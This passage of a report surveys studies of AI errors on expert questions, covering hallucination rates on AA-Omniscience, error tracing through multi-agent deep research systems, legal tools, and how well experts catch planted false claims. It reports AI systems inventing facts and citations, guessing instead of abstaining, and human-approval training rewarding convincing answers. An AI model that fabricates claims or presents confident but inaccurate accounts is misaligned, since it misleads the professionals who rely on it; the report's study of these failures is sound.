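Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score for support in the previous table but has the worst score in this one. The studies used different tasks and set-ups, but the contrast illustrates that citing a page accurately and choosing the right page are separate skills.

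Perplexity's product came first on Perplexity's own test, which is a reason for caution. However, the team sent a task back for revision if Perplexity's system scored above 90% on it, which works against its advantage. The tasks are also harder than usual because the team started from requests where users had shown they were unhappy with an answer.

Total scores on *DRACO* have risen since then. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, compared with 70.5% for the best system in the original paper. Anthropic ran the newer test itself and used a different model as judge, which can change scores considerably. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with one judge and 58.8% with another. The tracker gives only totals, so it does not show whether models now choose better sources.

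### Truth

A suitable source can still be wrong. The report described earlier, for example, accurately repeated a paper's mistake. To check whether a claim is true, someone has to compare it with the wider literature, as the doctoral students did for *DeepFact*, and that takes far more work than opening one page.

Software can do part of this work. The checker that Huang and colleagues built for *DeepFact* searches the literature itself. It gave the right verdict on 83.4% of claims in their test set, 14.3 percentage points more than the best earlier deep research checker. It still got about one claim in six wrong, so a sentence it approves may still be false.

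### How errors enter a system of several models

Many deep research systems divide the work among several models. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and a coordinating model turns the notes into a report. Each model usually treats the text it gets from the previous one as correct.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August, traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. One example from AI-Q, a system from the chip maker Nvidia, shows how a false claim acquires real citations:

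1. A search tool summarised articles about a new US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would put tracking data into joint databases and share it with civilian users, which none of the retrieved pages stated.
2. A second model repeated this claim in a research note and attached the addresses of real articles about the office.
3. The coordinating model wrote in the report that there were plans to put the data into shared databases, and it kept the citations.

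All the fabricated content came from the search tool. The later models conveyed their input accurately, and the final sentence had working, relevant links that did not support it.

To find where an error began, the researchers compared a faulty sentence in the final report with the notes the coordinating model had received. If the notes did not support the sentence, or if the model had mishandled their citations, they attributed the error to the coordinating model. Otherwise, they moved back to the model that wrote the note and repeated the comparison. A language model made these judgments, which matched the human labels on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

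In AI-Q, about 200 of the 236 errors (84.7%) in final reports over 20 tasks began with the coordinating model. Roughly 30% of these were invented content, and the rest were citation faults. In one report, the model paraphrased a note about Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the link to the letter. The note had quoted the letter, so the sentence was probably accurate, but a reader had no way to check it.

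The method also makes the coordinating model look somewhat worse than it is. Tracing starts with that model and stops at the first fault, so if a note contained an invented claim and the coordinating model then lost the claim's citation, the method counted only the coordinating model's fault. When the researchers sampled each model's work separately, 30.9% of the coordinating model's sentences had a fault, compared with 70.8% for the model that wrote the notes, though many faulty notes presumably never reached the report.

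The other two systems showed a different pattern. In MS-Agent, the coordinating model and a model that drafted chapters each caused about half the errors, and only about 11% of the errors were inventions. TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout, and 95% of its errors were inventions. It often cited a source for a precise statistic that the source did not contain. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the models explains this difference better than the way the systems divide the work, though they did not test this by swapping models.

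Errors were rare when a model handled one page at a time. They appeared in 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts from single pages and 0.9% of MS-Agent's summaries of single pages. When AI-Q's search tool summarised several pages together, 62.0% of the summaries had errors. This fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that a model's claims are less well supported as it searches more.

As a possible remedy, Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with extracts from the original pages, and the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the coordinating model not to use information without a citation worked about as well. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than five points.

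### Legal research tools

In law, it is particularly hard to check whether a source supports a claim, because a real case on the right subject can be cited for a point of law the court did not decide. Suppose a landlord argues that tenants who pay late lose the right to repairs, and the court describes this argument for a page before rejecting it. A search tool may retrieve only that page, and a model may then cite the case for the rule the court rejected. The case exists and contains the words, so a quick search for the key phrase would seem to confirm the citation.

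In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put about 200 questions to research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it, even if the source was real. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Access to real cases therefore helped, but much less than LexisNexis implied when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

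Those tools are now more than two years old. Newer results from *DRACO* are encouraging about legal questions in general, though they come from a company testing its own product. Six of the seven systems did best in law, with Perplexity Deep Research scoring 90.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 with search scoring 88.6%. But none of these systems was built specifically for lawyers, and only about three of the 33 criteria in a typical law task concerned citations, so a system could score 90% and still cite a case for a rule that the court had rejected.

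## How often do current models get expert questions wrong, and is the rate falling?

The error rate depends heavily on the kind of question. On short specialist questions with one right answer, the most accurate model of late 2026 is wrong about one time in eight, while the most accurate models a year earlier were wrong at least two times in five. Specialists who judge longer answers find faults more often, but most of their published results are for 2025 models.

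### Short specialist facts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. The questions cover law, health, business, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Models answer from memory, without search, and may decline to answer.

The test's most quoted result is its "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as

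wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to these instead of abstaining or answering partially. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. Ignoring partial answers, it gives about 24 wrong answers (59% of the other 40) and abstains on about 16. A reader who took 59% to be the share of all questions answered wrongly would overestimate the errors by a factor of about two and a half.

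The last column below estimates the wrong answers for models tested in autumn 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | November | about 57% | about 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% | 12 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% | at most 11 |
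| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% | at most 4 |

The estimates use the test's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combined with a 50% hallucination rate, that implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks the model second to Fable 5.2 for accuracy, so its accuracy was probably between 65% and 79%. The Gemini figures are upper limits, because a model's share of wrong answers can't exceed its hallucination rate.

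The rate also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

The Gemini models make fewer errors partly because they leave more questions unanswered. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest net score in the October comparison, 48, so Gemini 4 Argon scored at most that. Given Argon's 4% hallucination rate, it would answer at most about 50 of 100 questions correctly and perhaps two to four incorrectly, while Opus 5.5 would give about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones.

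Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and by that measure Opus 5.5 does at least as well. If it subtracted three points, as in one of the schemes Kalai and colleagues proposed, Opus 5.5 would score about 13, and Argon would need only 23 right answers in 100 to beat it. A lawyer who can look up whatever the model doesn't answer might well prefer Argon.

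A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines nearly every question it would get wrong. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from before the October revision of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### A year of change on the same test

The next table shows how the most accurate models have scored on AA-Omniscience since its launch. The 2025 figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test. The shares of wrong answers and the last three hallucination rates were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point or two.

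| Model | Tested by | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | mid-2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | October 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | November 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Progress was uneven. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 57% was only one percentage point higher than the 56% Artificial Analysis had already recorded for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 also guessed so often that Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of only 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33. Most of the fall in errors came in the second half of 2026.

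The last row uses the test as revised in October, but the improvement probably isn't due to easier questions. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected or clarified faulty ones. Models' net scores fell by two points on average.

Models now make fewer errors mainly because they know more. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to give the right answer to 21% of questions. It was wrong on 12% of all questions, but would have been wrong on about 18% if it had guessed as readily as GPT-5.5. So of the 25-point drop in wrong answers between the two models, about 19 points came from knowing more answers and six from abstaining more. The models come from different companies, so this split describes only the difference between these two products. It does suggest that models still tend to guess despite knowing much more.

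Memory remains a weak point on harder questions too. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the expert-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam, is split evenly between reasoning questions and knowledge questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half.

None of these results measures how often a chatbot with search gets a specialist fact wrong, and search should lower the rate. They also provide little evidence about underspecified questions, since the October revision rewrote ambiguous ones.

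### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most tests ask each question once, so they can miss errors that appear only on some tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

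Each family of four questions has an original and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the test harder for models than a random selection of easy questions would be.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a question family correctly across repeated tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five models got every family right at least some of the time, so they were able to answer the questions but did so unreliably.

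These are not expert questions, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, so the 86% should not be applied to written questions about law or medicine. A small error rate per test question adds up over a long answer. If each statement in a report had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, a report with 20 statements would be free of errors only 54% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This matters for professionals who give a chatbot charts or scanned tables, since a model may misread a number in an image and then reason correctly from the wrong number.

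### News and medical answers judged by specialists

Longer answers have no answer key, so somebody has to judge them. The largest such study for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages.

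beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that the journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. The 45% figure also counts poor sourcing, even in answers whose statements are all true, though it is often quoted as the share of answers that were false.

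Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. If each assistant contributed the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, even though the assistants could look up the questions.

The study is the second round, after a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. The BBC's results improved somewhat between the two. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A third round would be valuable because the assistants tested were several generations behind those of late 2026.

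In a 2026 audit in *BMJ Open*, Tiller and colleagues rated about half of 250 chatbot answers to health questions as problematic, and about a fifth as highly problematic. These figures are a poor estimate of how often a current model misleads a doctor who asks a careful clinical question. The researchers tested the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek available in February 2025, and they worded questions to draw out bad advice on subjects where misinformation is common, such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition.

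Wu and colleagues' clinical test, which included models from 2026, is more relevant to that situation. Its rates of potential harm are far below 50%, but they include only severe errors. Neither study shows how fast medical errors are falling, since the studies used different questions and definitions of error, which could explain the whole difference between their rates.

### Professional work

OpenAI's GDPval tests whether models can do professional tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation, across 44 occupations in nine industries. In the original version, people who work in the occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

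OpenAI reported that the graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons in September 2025. It reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These results are the best evidence that models have improved quickly at work with no single right answer.

It is not an error rate, however, because a grader may prefer a model's report that is clear and complete but contains a wrong figure, and a losing report may contain no mistakes. The tasks also come with a detailed brief and the necessary files, which remove much of the work of deciding what the client wants, the step where many plausible wrong answers begin.

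Artificial Analysis created a variant called GDPval-AA, which is easy to confuse with the original. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, it used Gemini 3 Pro instead of human professionals to choose the better of two models' outputs. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. At the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 had 1428 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1399, so GPT-5.2 should win about 54% of their contests. Because the ratings only compare models with each other, they don't measure how often either one makes errors. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index in October 2026.

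Models score lower on GDP.pdf, a stricter test made by the company Surge AI. It has models work from long professional documents and checks their answers against detailed criteria for each task. The best model in October 2026, Muse Wonder Full, met every criterion on only 33% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. An answer fails if it misses even one minor criterion, so the other 67% were not necessarily bad. But a professional who must sign off a document may still have to find and correct a single missing item.

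The results of GDPval and GDP.pdf are compatible, because a model's work can usually be as good as a professional's and still usually have at least one fault. The professional's work may have faults too.

### Are errors disappearing, or only the checkable ones?

An optimistic reading of these results is that wrong answers are a temporary weakness. The most accurate model's share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell from at least 39% to about 12% in a year, and GDPval scores rose steeply over six months. At least one model also makes some errors of interpretation less often. GPT-6.1 Sol did far better than the other models with Yadav and colleagues' vaguely labelled fund data.

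Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their argument is about whether AI can automate AI research, not about chatbots' answers to experts. It applies to those answers only if choosing a definition or weighing sources is hard for models for the same reasons that choosing a research question is.

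Such a gap is plausible because developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and coding, where software can check the result and reward the model automatically. For a question such as which measure of market share suits a client, no program can supply a reliable reward, and human raters may reward an answer for being convincing, as the experiments on training with human approval suggested.

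*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), from Kapoor and colleagues' own project, provides some of the direct evidence. In two cases, AI agents wrote research papers on subjects that human researchers had already studied. Researchers who had written the human papers reviewed the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both rejections.

The reviewers' complaints resemble the errors described in earlier sections. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signals existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other reviewer, David Africa, found a paper so heavily hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done. The rejections were not very surprising, since people surveyed about the experiment had given a median probability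 of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar result in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On METR's other tasks, the length of task that models could complete kept growing exponentially.

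This is stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Two rejected papers and a set of unhelpful test designs show that models were weak at open-ended work in 2026, but not how weak they were in 2025, so they cannot establish whether open-ended performance is improving or how fast. The papers' reviewers had also chosen their own approaches in the same area, and might have judged a different approach more harshly.

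*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. The estimates for the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

Although progress has been slower than predicted, it has not been slow. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates did not divide simply between checkable and open-ended tasks. They were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, although code is among the easier things to test automatically. Some of the gap Naam describes may therefore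 come from the unfamiliar systems and missing information in real workplaces, as much as from a lack of judgment.

The two readings are also more compatible than they seem, because both allow the total number of errors to fall. In an invented example, 100 answers from an old model contain 30 wrong facts and 20 unsuitable definitions, while 100 answers from a new model contain 8 and 15. The total falls by more than half, but unsuitable definitions rise from 40% to 65% of the errors. A user would see fewer errors, but a quick check against a source would miss a larger share of them.

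The decline in wrong answers to short factual questions is well established. Based on GDPval, models have very likely improved on open-ended questions too, but nobody has shown whether errors there are falling as fast.

### Data that could tell the readings apart

A decisive study would ask successive models the same open-ended questions and have specialists mark the errors without knowing which model wrote each answer. The models would also answer a matched set of factual questions from the same fields. If both error rates fell by about the same proportion, the optimistic reading would be right. If factual errors fell by two thirds while unsuitable definitions and missing qualifiers barely changed, Kapoor and colleagues' view would extend to expert questions.

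The specialists would need to record the kind of error as well as an overall preference, because a preference score can rise while the number of errors stays the same. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work described by Artificial Analysis, partly meets this need. It covers 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, and its current version checks every document a model produces against the source material. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria. This check can catch an invented clause, but it is less likely to catch a true statement that answers a question the client didn't ask.

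Repeating existing studies would be cheaper than starting new ones. A third round of the EBU's study, reusing the questions that still make sense, would show how the error rate for news is changing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended research tests regularly as models improve, which would show whether the chasm is growing in the field where they first described it.

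## Who notices the errors, and how many do experts miss?

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Having co-written it, Illingworth knew that the study was qualitative and did not look at memory. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with a group in Manchester that supports people with mental health needs and a group in Bristol that works with refugees and asylum seekers, then analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. The summary also dated the 2018 paper to 2019.

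The summary was well written and read like an abstract, and Illingworth thought a figure like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked". If someone else had written the paper, Illingworth could not have spotted the invention from the summary alone.

This is only one answer, from a model that Illingworth identifies only as the best of its time, so we can't tell from it how often such errors happen. But a paper's author is better placed than anyone to notice errors in an answer about it, and most people who read a chatbot's answers know much less about the subject.

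### What an expert can compare an answer with

An expert can check an answer against outside knowledge, such as the usual size of a quantity. A memory researcher who had never seen Illingworth's paper might still have asked what the 27% was a percentage of and whether any reading exercise has an effect that large. Illingworth could check the figure more quickly, because a study that analyses poems does not produce a percentage for memory. Evans used the same kind of knowledge to question Kantar's Japanese figures.

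Experts also know what a full answer should contain. One of the scientists who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach with a large amount of one type of data. The answer covered efficiency and complexity, which were relevant, but left out the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially, which causes all the other computing problems. A reader who didn't know about the exponential growth would see a reasonable list of limitations and not notice the omission.

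People outside a field have a harder time learning the reputations of its sources. Evans knew where Statcounter and Statista get their numbers, but most readers know them only as two companies with similar names that supply statistics.

Finally, an expert may notice that a question has more than one meaning or rests on a mistake. Evans saw at once that "adoption" could refer to several quantities. A NASA scientist asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", although the system only engages in a crash. The model didn't detect the conflict, and the scientist pointed out that a crash can't be nominal operation. This is obvious to anyone who works on such systems, but the wording of the question doesn't show it.

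This kind of knowledge can be too narrow to catch other errors. Illingworth's article later cites Peters and Chin-Yee's study of scientific summaries, and repeats that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalisations. That is a misreading of the odds ratio explained earlier, but the study's own abstract uses the same wording, so a reader who checked the source would have found the sentence confirmed. Knowing about poetry workshops doesn't help a reader spot this error, which takes some knowledge of statistics.

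### How other readers judge chatbot answers

Researchers at Radboud University reported in 2026 that readers rated fluent but false chatbot answers about as credible as curt correct ones. Most of the readers who had passed a knowledge quiz still missed the errors.

Accuracy may still have affected these readers' ratings, even though the true and false answers scored equally. The false answers were fluent and the correct ones were curt, so the effects of accuracy and style may have cancelled out. The result for the quiz-passers is more worrying for professionals, many of whom use chatbots on subjects they know moderately well. But passing a quiz takes much less knowledge than a specialist has, so the study doesn't show how specialists would have done.

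Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured readers' trust more exactly. They compared the probability a model gives its answer (its internal confidence) with how confident people were in that answer after reading the model's explanation. The difference is the "calibration gap". If a model gives its answers an average probability of 60% and readers' average confidence in them is 80%, the calibration gap is 20 percentage points. A second measure, the "discrimination gap", is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the readers' confidence does.

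Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, readers judged the accuracy of the answers better.

That last result suggests that some of the missing information is available but gets lost in the wording. But the hedges in the experiment were based on a measured probability, and Sadi and colleagues found that the hedges models produce unprompted are a much weaker guide. The experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions and models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o. They show how people read a chatbot's explanations, but the gap could be quite different for current models.

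In a study by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, people also trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation weakening people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgment. Sundar added that a reply to a person's own question seems tailored to it.

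Liao and Sundar also found that verification tools made users more sceptical. Scepticism is useful only if it falls mainly on false answers. In an earlier experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), researchers showed 419 people online a mixture of genuine content and text with minor or major hallucinations, and warned some of them about hallucinations. The warning made people rate both kinds of hallucinated text as less accurate but had no significant effect on their ratings of the genuine content.

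This is encouraging, although a general warning doesn't show which sentences are wrong. It presumably worked by prompting people to act on doubts they already had or could form. Readers may have no such doubts about a specialist subject, in which case the warning wouldn't help.

### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

If ordinary readers miss the errors, an expert could check the answer first. The ten NASA scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study were well placed to do this, because they were judging answers about papers they had written themselves.

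Each scientist had a two-hour session in two parts. In the first, they read the answers and commented freely. In the second, they went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the researchers' existing classification of errors. The table shows how many scientists reported some of the errors in each part.

| Error | Unprompted | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's content misinterpreted | 10 | 0 |
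| Right in general, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Main point missed | 8 | 1 |
| Question misread | 8 | 1 |
| A different question answered | 1 | 2 |
| A whole paper ignored | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |

The second column seems to count only new findings, since all ten scientists had already noticed misinterpretation and none reported it again.

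All ten scientists noticed misinterpretation without help, but only one noticed false citation details, such as wrong authors, journals or page numbers. That was by chance, because the system got the scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, many more noticed them, though the paper's table lists eight scientists and its text lists five. Even by the lower count, half the group had missed false citations on the first reading.

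All ten scientists compared the answers with their papers, and they were strict about numbers, figures and equations. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that many did not know language models invent citation details, and that checking those details was a burden in a short session. Only three of the ten regularly used language models for scholarly work, which fits the first explanation.

These figures count scientists, not errors, so "ten out of ten" means that each scientist noticed at least one misinterpretation. Any of them could have missed several more. The researchers did not plant errors or list them all, so the study can't show what share the scientists caught. A low count may also mean that an error was rare, since scientists could not notice invented table numbers if their answers contained none.

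The effect of the checklist is uncertain for a similar reason. Every scientist used it on a second look at the same answers, and no comparison group took a second look without it. Rereading alone would probably have turned up some errors, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in citation errors found, because rereading turned up so few errors in the other categories.

The errors the scientists noticed unprompted mostly took understanding to spot, while the ones they missed were mostly clerical. That is fairly convenient, because software can check an author's name against a library catalogue but can't easily tell that an answer has missed the point of a paper. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose dividing the work between experts and software accordingly. They also caution that an automatic judge built on a language model might miss citation errors just as the scientists did.

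The division isn't exact, however. With the checklist, two scientists found wrong details they had not mentioned before, and one realised that an answer had missed the main point. Experts would probably miss even more errors in ordinary use. The scientists knew that their job was to find faults, and some set traps, including one who wrote misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with them. Someone who wants an answer for a report due that afternoon reads with a different aim. The checklist is not an obvious remedy for that reader, because the scientists found it tiring even in a study.

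### Specialists checking reports in their own field

To measure how many errors experts miss, researchers need a set of known errors. Huang and colleagues created one for *DeepFact*, their test for software that checks deep research reports.

Each doctoral student recruited for the study proposed six questions in an area where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Deep research systems wrote reports on the questions, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking, then judged about 40 claims in each. The students could look things up, and they knew that the claims included hidden tests they had to pass to receive full payment.

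Just under a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. Some were true claims with a narrow scope and a citation that the researchers had confirmed. The others were real sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to make them false, imitating the types of error described earlier:

- One report stated that a language learner's "grit", or perseverance, was among the factors associated with better listening scores, along with motivation and age. The altered version made grit the primary factor and gave the other two little influence.
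- A sentence about farm soil put antibiotic resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered version had one in every 300.
- Another sentence credited one finding to a 2025 paper and a second finding to a 2012 paper. The altered version swapped them.

Working alone, the students correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%), though they had described themselves as highly confident. They later saw how the researchers had made the claims and agreed with the intended verdict in 99.3% of cases, so faulty test items don't explain the result.

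The figure is easy to misread because most of the claims were false. The researchers aimed for four false claims to every true one, and the final set had 120 false and 23 true. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported, without reading any of them, would have scored 84%, much better than the students did. But 84% is not a standard of competence, because such a person would also reject every true sentence in a report and be useless as a checker. The comparison shows that the students were not suspicious enough for this particular set.

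It also means that most of their mistakes were false claims they accepted. They made 56 mistakes, of which at most 23 could have been true claims they rejected. If the scoring counted each verdict as either supported or unsupported, as it does elsewhere in the study, they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims, or 28% to 47%. That range is more useful than the 60.8% to anyone relying on an expert reader.

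The 60.8% figure is not the share of sentences that an expert would judge correctly in an ordinary report, where most sentences are true. Of the claims that the researchers had not altered, 27% lacked support. A checker who accepted every true claim in that group would be right about 87% of the time despite missing 47% of the false ones.

The hidden claims come from 15 reports at three per student, which implies only five students, so one inattentive person could have changed the result noticeably. The planted errors may also have been harder or easier to spot than natural ones. The researchers designed them to be subtle, but many natural errors are subtle too. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but experts in general could be reliable at this task only if these five students were very unusual.

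### What changed when models challenged the experts

In each of three further rounds, a model checked the same claims and gave its verdicts with reasons. When the model disagreed with the current verdict, the student decided which verdict had better evidence. The students did not know how good the models were, but the researchers had told them that both the models' verdicts and the students' own contained mistakes.

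| Round | Checked by | Hidden claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Students alone | 60.8% |
| 1 | Students, challenged by a general research agent using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Students, challenged by *DeepFact*'s own checker using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | Students, challenged by the same checker using GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of how the verdicts changed. Its totals match the first of these challenges, and converting its percentages into claims gives the following:

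| Student's verdict alone | Model's verdict | Claims | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | All stayed right |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 corrected, 8 still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 stayed right, 4 became wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | All still wrong |

The model alone was right about 104 claims and the students alone about 87, but together they were right about 115, so the students did more than copy the model. They accepted four out of five correct challenges and rejected a slightly higher share of mistaken ones. Judging between two arguments seems to have been much easier for them than finding the evidence.

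The last row shows the method's weakness. It sent only disagreements back to the students, so nobody re-examined a mistake that both the student and the model had made. Later rounds could send some of those claims back because a stronger model disagreed where the first one had not. After the third round, 13 of the 143 claims were still wrong.

Some of the improvement may have come from rechecking the claims, since no group of students rechecked them without a model's arguments. Extra hours are unlikely to be the main reason, because the three later rounds together took about half as much expert time as the first pass.

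Because 84% of the hidden claims were false, anything that made the students more suspicious would have raised their scores, even if it also made them reject more true claims. At 90.9%, they finally did better than someone who rejected everything, by ten claims. This is good evidence that reasoned challenges help experts catch planted errors. It is less clear how many sound sentences the students would wrongly reject in a normal report.

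In this experiment, the students formed their own view before they saw the model's output, and the challenges came from a system that had searched the literature separately from the one that wrote the report. A professional who asks a chatbot to criticise its own answer does not reproduce these conditions. The next section covers whether a second opinion improves finished work.

### How narrow expertise is

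A pilot that Huang and colleagues ran before the main experiment helps to explain the low scores. A single difficult claim could take hours to settle, and a report could contain hundreds of claims. Checkers focused well on the first few and then lost concentration.

Small differences in specialism also affected how well people checked reports. Someone who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate when checking a report about models that retrieve documents, and vice versa, though an outsider would probably call either person an expert on both subjects. Researchers who had moved to a new topic were less familiar with recent work on their old one.

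In the pilot, faculty members often had broader knowledge than doctoral students but paid less attention to fine detail, which is partly why the main study used students. Adding a second checker was of limited help, because a checker from a slightly different field tended to defer to the first. This increased their agreement without improving their accuracy.

The researchers give no figures, and their account comes from work on their own project, but it is consistent with the two main studies. The NASA scientists judged answers about papers they had written and noticed many errors unprompted, while the doctoral students judged claims from across their field and accepted a large share of the false ones. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but an expert's advantage probably shrinks quickly as questions move away from their own work.

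### Do readers stop looking as errors become rarer?

Illingworth reports getting almost no invented references from chatbots now, but worries that "we stop looking" when there are fewer mistakes to find. The errors Illingworth now encounters are overstated claims drawn from real sources. A summary may report a correlation as a cause, or present a paper's stated limitation as a key finding.

The experiments above can't test this worry, because the NASA scientists knew they were looking for faults and the doctoral students were paid to find them. People may check less when checking rarely turns anything up, but the effect would probably have to be large to cancel out the improvement in the models. Suppose an old model makes 20 errors in a long report and a careful reader catches 60% of them, leaving eight. A new model that makes five errors would leave fewer than that even if the reader caught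 none.

The calculation treats all errors as equal, but those that remain may be harder to notice (see the previous section). A reader used to error-free references may also take them as a sign that the rest of the answer is sound.

### Trusting a source again outside one's own field

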